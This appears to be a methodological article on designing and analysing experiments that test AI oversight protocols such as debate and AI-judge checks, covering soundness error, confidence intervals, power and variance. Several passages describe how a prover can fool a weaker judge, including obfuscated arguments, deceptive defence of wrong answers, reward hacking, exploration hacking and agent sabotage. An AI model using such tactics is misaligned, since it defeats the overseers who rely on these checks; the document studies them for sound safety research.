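# Statistical design of experiments that test AI verification protocols such as debate and judge-based checks

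## What an experiment on a verification protocol measures

A verification protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge decides whether to accept an answer from an AI system. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and it usually knows less, or can do less, than the system it checks. Interest in these protocols comes from AI safety research on scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward an AI system for good work when people can no longer judge that work efficiently. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

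This problem matters when developers train language models partly on verdicts about their outputs, because the model learns whatever wins approval, which can include passing off a wrong answer as a right one. Researchers call this reward hacking. The verdicts often come from another model, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for a developer to use its previous model as the judge while training the next one, which makes the judge the weaker party from the start. Ordinary users are in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to trust one chatbot's answer is already taking part in a simple verification protocol.

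That simple protocol is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it before giving a verdict. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a comparison for debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and the judge decides after reading the exchange. The hope is that an opponent of equal skill will point out flaws the judge would have missed. Experiments usually also have the judge answer alone, to check whether debate improves the judge's performance.

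### One experiment, step by step

Most experiments in this field are designed much like two 2024 studies, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues).

The experimenter starts by collecting questions with known answers. The protocols are meant for questions that have no answer key, but the experimenter needs a key to score the judge. Each such question is a task, though some papers use "task" for a whole dataset. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, 1,152 in all, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and images. For datasets with more than two options, they kept the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random. Working with known answers has a drawback, because tasks that people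 can check easily may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and so hide the ways they fail, as UK AISI's alignment team warns.

The experiment also needs a gap in knowledge or ability between the judge and the AI systems. Every design hides the answer key from the judge. Khan and colleagues also let only the debaters read the science-fiction stories that the questions were about. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge could trust those quotations without trusting the argument around them. The alternative is to show everyone the same material and use a less capable model as the judge. The choice affects how to interpret a good result, because a debate about a hidden text may help simply by giving the judge quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret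 the weaker gains in earlier studies with visible texts as a sign that part of the benefit in hidden-text studies came from access to quotations.

The experimenter then runs each protocol on the tasks. A trial is one run of one protocol on one task, ending in one verdict. A condition is the set of all trials that share a protocol, judge, AI system, prompt and subject area. To keep the comparison fair, Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, with 300 words per argument for a consultant and 150 for each debater, so that debate could not gain an advantage by supplying more text. They ran each consultancy twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. AI judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers also had those judges read each debate a second time with the order of the debaters swapped. They used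 judges who saw only the question as a lower reference point and judges who had the full story as an upper one.

Last, the experimenter compares the verdicts with the answer key. A judge can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The **soundness error** is the rate at which the judge accepts answers that are false.
- The **completeness error** is the rate at which the judge rejects answers that are true.

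The terms "soundness error" and "completeness error" come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define them formally in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*. In their definitions, the limit on soundness error must hold against every possible prover, whereas an experiment measures an average over the tasks and systems it used. Papers on AI judges more often call soundness error the "false positive rate" and completeness error the "false negative rate". According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model judging near the limit of its competence may make either error, rejecting a good answer for no good reason or overlooking the flaw in a bad one.

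Some designs cannot separate accepting a false answer from rejecting a true one. In a debate between two fixed answers, a judge who picks the false one makes both errors at once, so the experiment can report only accuracy. To measure soundness, the design needs one particular answer for the judge to accept or reject, as consultancy has. For debate, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the term "protagonist" for the debater whose side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, then split the verdicts by whether that answer was right. Elasky and colleagues built such an answer into their protocol, in which a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

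### Equal accuracy, unequal soundness

Suppose we test two protocols, each on 100 true and 100 false answers. Protocol A accepts 95 of the true answers and 30 of the false ones, while Protocol B accepts 80 true and 15 false. A's judge is right 95 + 70 = 165 times out of 200 and B's is right 80 + 85 = 165 times, so both have an accuracy of 82.5%. But A's soundness error, the share of false answers it accepts, is 30%, twice B's 15%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false answers would therefore prefer B, even though the two accuracies are equal.

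More refined summary scores do no better on this example. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four combinations of verdict and truth and is less distorted than accuracy when true and false answers are unequal in number. The coefficient is 0.67 for A and 0.65 for B. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of one score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, because a judge who always gives the same verdict can still score well on accuracy. Macro-F1 is 0.82 for both A and B. These scores are useful, but any single number weighs one kind of error against the other, so experiments need to report the two error rates side by side.

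Real judges differ at least this much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements of AI judges on mathematics, among them one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and another that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. On an even mix of true and false answers their accuracies would be about 75% and 79%, although one has a soundness error some seventeen times the other's. (The two judges faced different test sets, so this is no ranking.)

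Which error matters more depends on what the verdicts are for. Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That is a reason to prefer B for training. But a low soundness error proves little by itself, since a judge who rejects everything has a soundness error of zero. B's judge might reject more answers than A's without being any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A protocol is clearly better only if it lowers one error without raising the other.

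The mix of answers matters as well. An experimenter who assigns a consultant the wrong answer half the time has fixed the share of false answers at 50%, and in use the share could be almost anything. Write *f* for the share of submitted answers that are false, *s* for the soundness error and *c* for the completeness error. Then the share of accepted answers that are false is

*f·s* / (*f·s* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)).

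With the error rates of A and B held fixed, this gives:

| False answers among those submitted | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | False among accepted, A | False among accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 80.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 94.5% | 80.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The judges tied in accuracy only because half the answers were true and half were false. B has higher accuracy when most answers are false, and A does when most are true, even though neither judge has changed. In every row, a larger share of the answers B accepts are true.

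*When Does Verification Pay Off* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two columns into a measure of usefulness. The measure is how much accuracy would improve, compared with the AI system's answers in general, if the system kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. For a system that is right 50% of the time, A would raise accuracy to 76% and B to 84%.

Rejections are less reliable when false answers are rare. If 2% of answers are false, about 78% of the answers A rejects and 92% of those B rejects are true. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that look for fabricated citations, found the same effect with a real model, GPT-5.1. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

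The judge's raw acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the share of answers that are correct. In the original example, half the answers were correct, but A accepted 62.5% of them and B accepted 47.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of reporting the acceptance rate as if it were the share of correct answers, and shows how to adjust it once both error rates are known.

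### How much of a difference could be chance

A hundred false answers are a sample of those a judge might evaluate, and another hundred would give somewhat different rates. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of independent tasks. If A and B were each tested on a separate set of 100 false answers, A's soundness error of 30% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and B's 15% would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

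A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the experimenter repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. A's interval runs from 21% to 39% and B's from 8% to 22%. The difference between the two rates is 15 points, with a standard error of √(4.6² + 3.6²), or 5.8 points, so its interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. That interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the protocols differ in soundness even though their separate intervals overlap slightly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends reporting intervals on differences for this reason, and cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

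Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. If B's true soundness error is 15 points below A's, an experiment of this size will detect the difference about 73% of the time. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference the experiment would detect with a stated power, by convention 80%. It is roughly 2.8 standard errors of the difference, or 16 points here. The experiment would usually miss much smaller improvements. If the true rates were 20% and 15%, it would detect the gap only about 15% of the time, so failing to detect one would be very weak evidence that the protocols are equal. Halving the minimum detectable difference to 8 points requires four times as many false answers.

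Only false answers count towards *n* when an experiment measures soundness. This is easy to overlook when the AI system writes its own answers. One of Elasky and colleagues' test sets has 120 logic puzzles, and one of their debaters solves 62.5% of them unaided. At that rate, only about 45 answers would be wrong, and a soundness estimate based on them would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points if the measured rate were 30%.

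### What to replicate, how much, and what to use again

The formula for the standard error assumes 100 separate tasks. Ten false answers put through the protocol ten times each would also produce 100 verdicts, but those verdicts would contain much less information about false answers in general. The designer therefore has to choose what to replicate based on the intended conclusion. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ reliably on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Similarly, a claim about judges in general needs several judges, and the title of one study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), suggests that generalising from one kind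 of judge to another is risky.

**How much to replicate** depends on statistical power and budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends choosing numbers of test items and trials that balance the two. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used 1,152 questions, but running them across protocols, judges and variations took about five million calls to language models. With a fixed number of calls, a designer must choose between adding new tasks and running more trials on the existing ones.

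Running both protocols on the same tasks can make a comparison more precise, because a task that is hard under one protocol tends to be hard under the other, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared difficulty. Kenton and colleagues also reused whole transcripts. For the version of consultancy in which the AI chooses its side, they kept the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, instead of running new ones. Reuse is more limited with human judges, because someone who has judged a debate about a story already knows something about that story. Khan and colleagues let each story appear only once in their human experiments.

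## What the theory of soundness asks of an experiment

In the theory of interactive proofs, a judge (there called the verifier) has a soundness error of at most ε, a small number fixed in advance, if

for every false claim *x* and every strategy *P* of the prover: Pr[the verifier accepts *x* when *P* defends it] ≤ ε.

The soundness bound must hold for every false claim and every prover, not just on average, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. The probability in the bound comes only from the verifier's random choices. Completeness is a weaker requirement, since each true claim needs only one prover strategy that convinces the verifier with high probability.

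A guarantee this strong is possible when the verifier can ask the right random questions. Shu and colleagues give the example of a prover who claims that two graphs (points joined by lines) differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If one is just a relabelling of the other, the shuffled copy gives no information about which was picked, so any prover has exactly a one-half chance of being right. A prover making a false claim therefore has a 2⁻²⁴ chance, about one in 17 million, of passing 24 independent rounds.

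The graph problem belongs to Merlin-Bench, the researchers' benchmark of 100 test cases from 15 kinds of problem. Six of those kinds use an abstract protocol with several rounds, and for all six the researchers proved a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or one in 8.4 million. They did not measure the error. The benchmark generates only true claims, and its score is the share of them that an AI agent proves. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, proved 62 of 100. The researchers' pipeline does submit some invalid proofs to each verifier, but to check the software.

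Nobody has a comparable proof for a person or a language model judging a debate, so the judge's error rate has to be measured by experiment.

### Worst-case error and average error

The probability that the judge accepts false claim *x* when prover *P* defends it is *s*(*x*, *P*). The theory limits the largest value of *s* over all false claims and all provers. An experimenter samples false claims, chooses a prover and reports the fraction of claims that the judge accepts. That fraction estimates the average of *s* over the population of false claims, for that one prover.

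A judge's average error can be far below its worst-case error. A judge who always accepts 1% of false claims and always rejects the other 99% has an average error of 1% and a worst-case error of 100%. The average is the figure that matters if the AI system's mistakes fall at random, but not if something steers them towards the claims the judge always accepts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation does steer them, because it leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

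The average error rate can vary widely between sets of tasks, even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions in good faith and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as verifier. Of the wrong answers that Sonnet never revised, Haiku accepted 7 of 47 (15%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 134 of 417 (32%) on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The models and the protocol were the same, so the protocol's soundness error has no single value unless the tasks are specified.

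The choice of prover matters as much. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that an ordinary experiment could easily miss. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number must have a factor, but no known method finds it in reasonable time. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range is empty. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If one claim in ten is false at each of four levels of splitting, an opponent who guesses will expose the lie in one debate out of 10,000. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unprompted in earlier experiments. A protocol could do well on reading-comprehension questions, where debaters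 have little use for such arguments, and still fail whenever a debater makes one.

Experimenters therefore try to make the prover more likely to fool the verifier. In two further tests in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the researchers gave Sonnet, the prover, the right answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%) in the first test. In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

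Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, though the comparison is imprecise because there were only 47 such mistakes. A plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where the verifier is also weak, while the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too. So instructing a prover to deceive does not by itself make a test harder than ordinary use.

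Training the prover to persuade goes further, because training searches for arguments that work on this particular judge. But the search can miss some of them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry that a capable model might avoid trying some strategies so that training does not reinforce them. They call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Each prover tested gives an estimate of a lower limit on the worst-case error, and testing more provers can raise that limit but cannot establish an upper limit.

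### Claiming only what the data show

*Trust but Verify* responds to this problem by not claiming soundness. Its protocol copies the form of an interactive proof, in which a prover model defends an answer point by point and a verifier model challenges the weakest point. The paper states that the formal guarantees do not carry over to language models, and it assumes that the prover defends its honest best answer. It instead claims empirical separation, meaning that answers the verifier accepts without any revision are right more often than the rest. On GPQA Diamond, 84% to 98% of the answers accepted without revision were right, depending on the models, which was 7 to 35 percentage points higher than the share for the remaining answers.

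Separation helps people decide which answers to trust, but it is weak evidence of soundness. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover and the smaller Flash-Lite as verifier, 97% of the answers accepted without revision were right, mostly because Gemini was seldom wrong. Only eight of its initial answers were wrong, and Flash-Lite accepted three of them, which is compatible with a soundness error anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

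On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were 7 points *less* accurate than the rest. Nobody can calculate this difference without an answer key, so *Trust but Verify* seems wrong to treat the reversal as a warning sign that is available without ground truth. The reversal is also uncertain, since the later paper, by the same three researchers, gives a 95% interval from −13.9 to +0.1 points.

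### Choosing the most persuasive prover

An experimenter who wants a demanding test may try several provers and keep the one that fools the judge most often. On average, that prover's score will overstate the true rate at which it fools the judge. Suppose ten provers each have a true rate of 20%, and the experimenter tests each on a separate set of 100 false claims. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. The selected prover will appear to fool the judge about 26% of the time, but on fresh tasks it will do so about 20% of the time.

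Real provers differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, but measuring how much requires choosing the prover on one set of tasks and estimating its error on another. Likewise, if an experimenter rewrites a persuasion prompt until it works well on a fixed set of questions, its error needs to be estimated on new ones.

Overestimating a soundness error is a cautious mistake, but an experimenter who selects the judge or protocol with the lowest measured error will tend to underestimate its true error. If ten protocols all have a true soundness error of 20%, the lowest measured error among them will be about 14%, and a developer who reports that figure will be claiming an improvement that does not exist.

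### When repetition helps

The graph example reaches an error probability of one in 17 million by repeating a test that a cheating prover passes half the time. With an AI judge, the benefit of repetition depends on whether the judge's errors are independent across runs. Suppose experimenters run the protocol five times and accept an answer only if the judge accepts it every time. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of the time, independently on each run, the probability of five wrong acceptances is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If instead the judge wrongly accepts answers on the same 20% of tasks in every run, the error after five runs is still 20%.

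In general, the error after *k* required acceptances is the average of *s*(*x*)ᵏ over tasks, where *s*(*x*) is the judge's chance of accepting false claim *x* on a single run. It is never smaller than the average error raised to the power *k*, and the more tasks differ from one another, the larger it is. In each column below, the error on a single run is 20%:

| Acceptances required | Every task fools the judge 20% of the time | Half the tasks 35%, half 5% | One task in ten always, the rest 11% | One task in five always, the rest never |
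|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.3% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.26% | 10.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.0014% | 10.0% | 20% |

An experiment with one run per task cannot distinguish these four judges. After five runs, even the second judge, whose tasks differ only moderately, has eight times the error of the first.

There are good reasons to expect shared errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that AI systems with the same weights, training data and training process may make more correlated mistakes than people do. A post on the paper, under the same title, adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. People share blind spots too, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

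Repetition works in the graph example because the limit of one half holds for every false claim in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases a rule for human verifiers on the same condition. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the next check, given everything so far and allowing for mistakes by the person. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/*q* after each passed check. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen soundness error. The researchers prove that the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does and even if the rounds are not independent. With *q* = 20% and δ = 5%, two passed checks are enough, because they bring the score to 5 × 5 = 25, above the required 20.

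The hard part is justifying *q*. A measured error of 20% would not justify it, and the paper rejects success rates averaged over people, rounds or tasks as evidence. The limit has to come from the structure of the task. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one requirement at random from a complete list of 100. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so the check has at least a 1% chance of finding it. That limit is rigorous but weak. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, reaching δ = 5% takes more than 300 passed checks.

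Requiring the judge to accept an answer several times also makes it reject more true answers. A judge who wrongly rejects 5% of true answers will reject about 23% of them if five independent acceptances are required. One Merlin-Bench protocol avoids this by running 128 independent challenges and requiring the prover to pass only 64, which keeps both error rates very low. Repeating until the judge accepts once instead lets through more false claims. *Trust but Verify* considers restarting a dialogue until the verifier accepts, and acknowledges that such a verdict would be optimistic. If the verifier had an independent 20% chance of accepting a false claim on each attempt, five attempts would let through 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of false claims.

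### What zero observed failures can establish

Suppose the judge rejects all *n* false claims in an experiment. The observed soundness error is zero, but the true average error need not be. If that average is *s*, the probability of seeing no acceptances in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *s* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

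Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. So 300 clean tasks show that the average error is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%. A single acceptance among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To support the figure that Shu and colleagues proved, one in 8.4 million, an experimenter would need about 25 million false claims without one acceptance, and would still have only an average. (Comparing two protocols takes a different calculation, because the experimenter must estimate a difference.)

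The limit applies only to the population from which the experimenter drew the tasks, with the same judge, prover and prompts. If the tasks are random draws from a collection of physics questions, the limit covers that collection, but not chemistry questions or next year's model. If the experimenter picked the tasks by hand, it is hard to say which population the limit covers. The tasks must also be independent. Suppose 300 questions come from 30 texts, and a judge who misreads a text gets all ten questions about it wrong. The effective number of tasks is then 30, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Even if the average error rate is below 1%, there may be a small set of false claims that the judge accepts every time. A population of a million false claims could contain nearly 10,000 of them.

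### What safety arguments based on debate need

Whether an average is good enough depends on what it is used to show. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer uses debate to train the agent to answer correctly in all but a fraction ε of cases. Buhl and colleagues assume a setting where a few bad actions cannot do serious harm. If successful sabotage takes *Z* bad actions, the developer compares *Z* with the number the agent is likely to take.

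If sabotage requires many bad actions, an average error rate is useful evidence, but it is not enough on its own. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a project with an error rate of 1% makes ten bad ones on average. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is negligible. But the average would be the same if the agent took 50 bad actions in one project out of five and none in the others, and the chance of sabotage would then be 20%. Buhl and colleagues guard against coordination between projects by resetting the agent's data centre after each one. The developer still needs evidence about how errors cluster within a project.

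Judge error matters earlier in the argument, because the agent learns from the judge's verdicts. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they ask for limits only on systematic error, both between human judgement and the truth and between human judgement and the model that imitates it during training. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) similarly treats the human judge as a source of random answers, so asking often enough removes the noise. He makes robustness to systematic error a separate requirement.

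Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, could give the first of the two limits. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. They also propose using a research paper from the agent only if it passes a debate *n* times out of *n*. This is the repetition rule, and its value depends on how much the *n* debates share their errors.

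Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, is designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover earns a reward only by showing that a particular probability is wrong in a particular direction. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their soundness theorem in July 2026 after finding an error in an earlier version. The theorem covers every prover strategy within a given class but averages over questions, so, as they state, the judge may be wrong on some questions.

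The theorem leaves out judge error because it treats human judgement as the definition of a correct answer. But one of its conditions suggests how accurate a judge would have to be. The protocol is useful only for stable arguments, meaning that if each sub-claim has a probability of at most *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ*e* of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. In the paper's example, where two-thirds of published studies support a drug and the claim is that most do, ρ is 4. Errors can grow by that factor at every level of an argument. With three levels, a judge error of 0.1% on the final questions guarantees only that the error at the top is at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 0.1%, or 6.4%. An experiment with 3,000 tasks and no judge errors could support an error rate of 0.1%, but only as an average over its tasks, and the calculation requires that rate to hold for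 every question to which the prover might lead the judge.

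## More tasks or more trials per task: the variance calculation

An experimenter who can run 500 trials of each protocol could use 500 false answers once each or 100 false answers five times each. Using 500 answers gives a more precise estimate of how much the protocols differ in soundness, and a variance calculation shows how much more precise. It also shows when fewer tasks with more trials each are the better choice, which is mainly when tasks are expensive. Researchers in educational testing developed the calculation as part of generalizability theory, and Miller applied it to language models in 2024.

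### Where the variance comes from

Each task *i* is a false answer, which the judge would accept at some long-run rate *a* under protocol A and *b* under protocol B. The difference *d* = *a* − *b* is how much sounder B is on that task, and the experimenter wants to estimate the average of *d* over the whole population of false answers. This estimate can be off for two reasons.

- **Between-task variance** (σ_b²) is how much *d* varies from task to task. A debate might expose an arithmetic slip that a consultant could talk the judge past, yet make no difference to a claim whose flaw neither debater can find. Difficulty that affects both protocols equally cancels in the subtraction.
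- **Within-task variance** (σ_w²) is how much the result varies between trials on the same task. The AI systems write different arguments each time, and an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript. If different people judge the repeats, differences between judges add to it.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a task, with acceptance rate *a* under A and *b* under B. The difference between one verdict under A and an independent one under B has variance *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*), and σ_w² is the average of this variance over tasks. If the judge accepts a false answer 30% of the time under A and 10% under B, the variance for that task is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30.

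Now suppose the experimenter runs each protocol *m* times on each of *n* tasks. Averaging the *m* results on one task divides the within-task variance by *m* but leaves *d* as it was, so each task's average has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*. Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides all of that by *n*:

variance of the estimated difference = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*).

New tasks shrink both terms, while extra trials on the same tasks shrink only the second.

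Suppose σ_w² is 0.30 and σ_b² is 0.04, which means B's advantage typically varies by about 20 percentage points from task to task. With 500 tasks and one trial each, the variance is 0.04/500 + 0.30/500 = 0.00068, and the standard error is 2.6 points. With 100 tasks and five trials each, the variance is 0.04/100 + 0.30/500 = 0.0010, and the standard error is 3.2 points. The within-task term is the same in both plans, but the between-task term is five times larger with 100 tasks. Adding more trials per task would not reduce that term, so the standard error with 100 tasks cannot fall below 2.0 points.

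### How repeated trials overstate the sample

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks: ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). Here it is 0.04/0.34, or 0.12. Writing σ² for the total variance, we can rearrange the formula:

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*) = (σ² + (*m* − 1)σ_b²)/(*nm*) = (σ²/*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/*nm* is the variance the estimate would have if all *nm* trials were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within tasks inflates that variance. With five trials per task it is 1 + 4 × 0.12, or 1.47, so 500 trials of each protocol give about as much precision as 340 independent ones. Treating all 500 as independent would give a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 3.2, and the resulting "95%" interval would contain the true difference only about 89% of the time.

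The variance inflation can be much larger for a single success rate or error rate, because task difficulty no longer cancels. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) ran AI agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use. On the 53 easiest questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 22.7% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.56, or about 36, so the 3,392 trials give about as much precision as 93 independent ones.

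One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend divides by the total number of trials, which would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 points. They report an interval of ±8.7 points, which is what the question averages give. Miller had already warned against pooling repeated answers, as that formula does.

The remedy is simple. The analyst averages the trials within each task, treats the *n* averages as the data, and calculates the standard error from how much they vary. This includes both components automatically, even with one trial per task, as long as the tasks are independent. (Questions about the same text usually are not.)

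### Estimating the components from a pilot

The experimenter needs separate estimates of the two components to choose *m*, and that takes a pilot with repeated trials. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe one that uses 100 random tasks with ten runs each. Adapted to a comparison of protocols, the calculation has three steps:

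1. For each task and protocol, take the acceptance rate *p* over the *m* pilot trials and calculate *p*(1 − *p*) × *m*/(*m* − 1). The last factor corrects for the small number of trials.
2. Add the two protocols' values for each task and average over tasks. This estimates σ_w².
3. Calculate the variance of the observed differences across tasks and subtract σ_w²/*m*. This estimates σ_b².

The subtraction is necessary because noise makes the observed differences vary more than the true ones. In the running example, the observed differences in a pilot with ten trials per task would have a variance of about 0.07, of which 0.30/10 = 0.03 is noise. With two trials per task, the variance would be about 0.19, of which 0.30/2 = 0.15 is noise, and an experimenter who forgot to subtract it would overestimate σ_b² nearly fivefold.

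Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of the intraclass correlation fell as they added trials, from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but much of it arises because their formula leaves out the subtraction. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, the omission alone would raise the estimate from 0.774 with 64 trials to 0.796 with two, and they reported 0.797. Adding tasks does not reduce the bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the uncorrected method with five answers per question on a mathematics benchmark and found a relative error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

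Even with the correction, a pilot with two trials per task gives an imprecise estimate of the between-task variance. In the running example, where that variance is 0.04, 100 tasks would give a standard error of roughly 0.03 with two trials per task and roughly 0.01 with ten. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) saw this instability in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, which compared two ways for an AI agent to search the web before answering a question. When they went from two searches per question to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance between questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%.

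An experimenter who keeps *m* the same as in the pilot can skip the decomposition and multiply the pilot's standard error by √(pilot tasks/planned tasks). This kind of scaling predicted Ning and colleagues' later standard errors to within 3.5%, about as well as their full model did.

### Measured sizes

Much of the variance in a single system's accuracy usually lies between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured intraclass correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents. With correlations in this range, running more trials per task soon stops improving the estimate.

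For differences between two systems on the same tasks, however, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the within-task component was typically larger than the between-task component. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the between-task standard error was usually less than half the within-task one, which puts the intraclass correlation below 0.2. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on software problems, the between-task standard error was about one-sixth of the within-task one, which puts the correlation at about 0.03. The 0.12 in the running example lies between these values.

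None of these measurements compared verification protocols, so they are only a rough guide. Two protocols that use the same judge and AI systems might behave like Wang's closely related models. But if debate helps the judge greatly on some false answers and misleads the judge on others, the between-task variance would be large even if the average difference were zero. Estimating this variance requires a pilot on the actual protocols.

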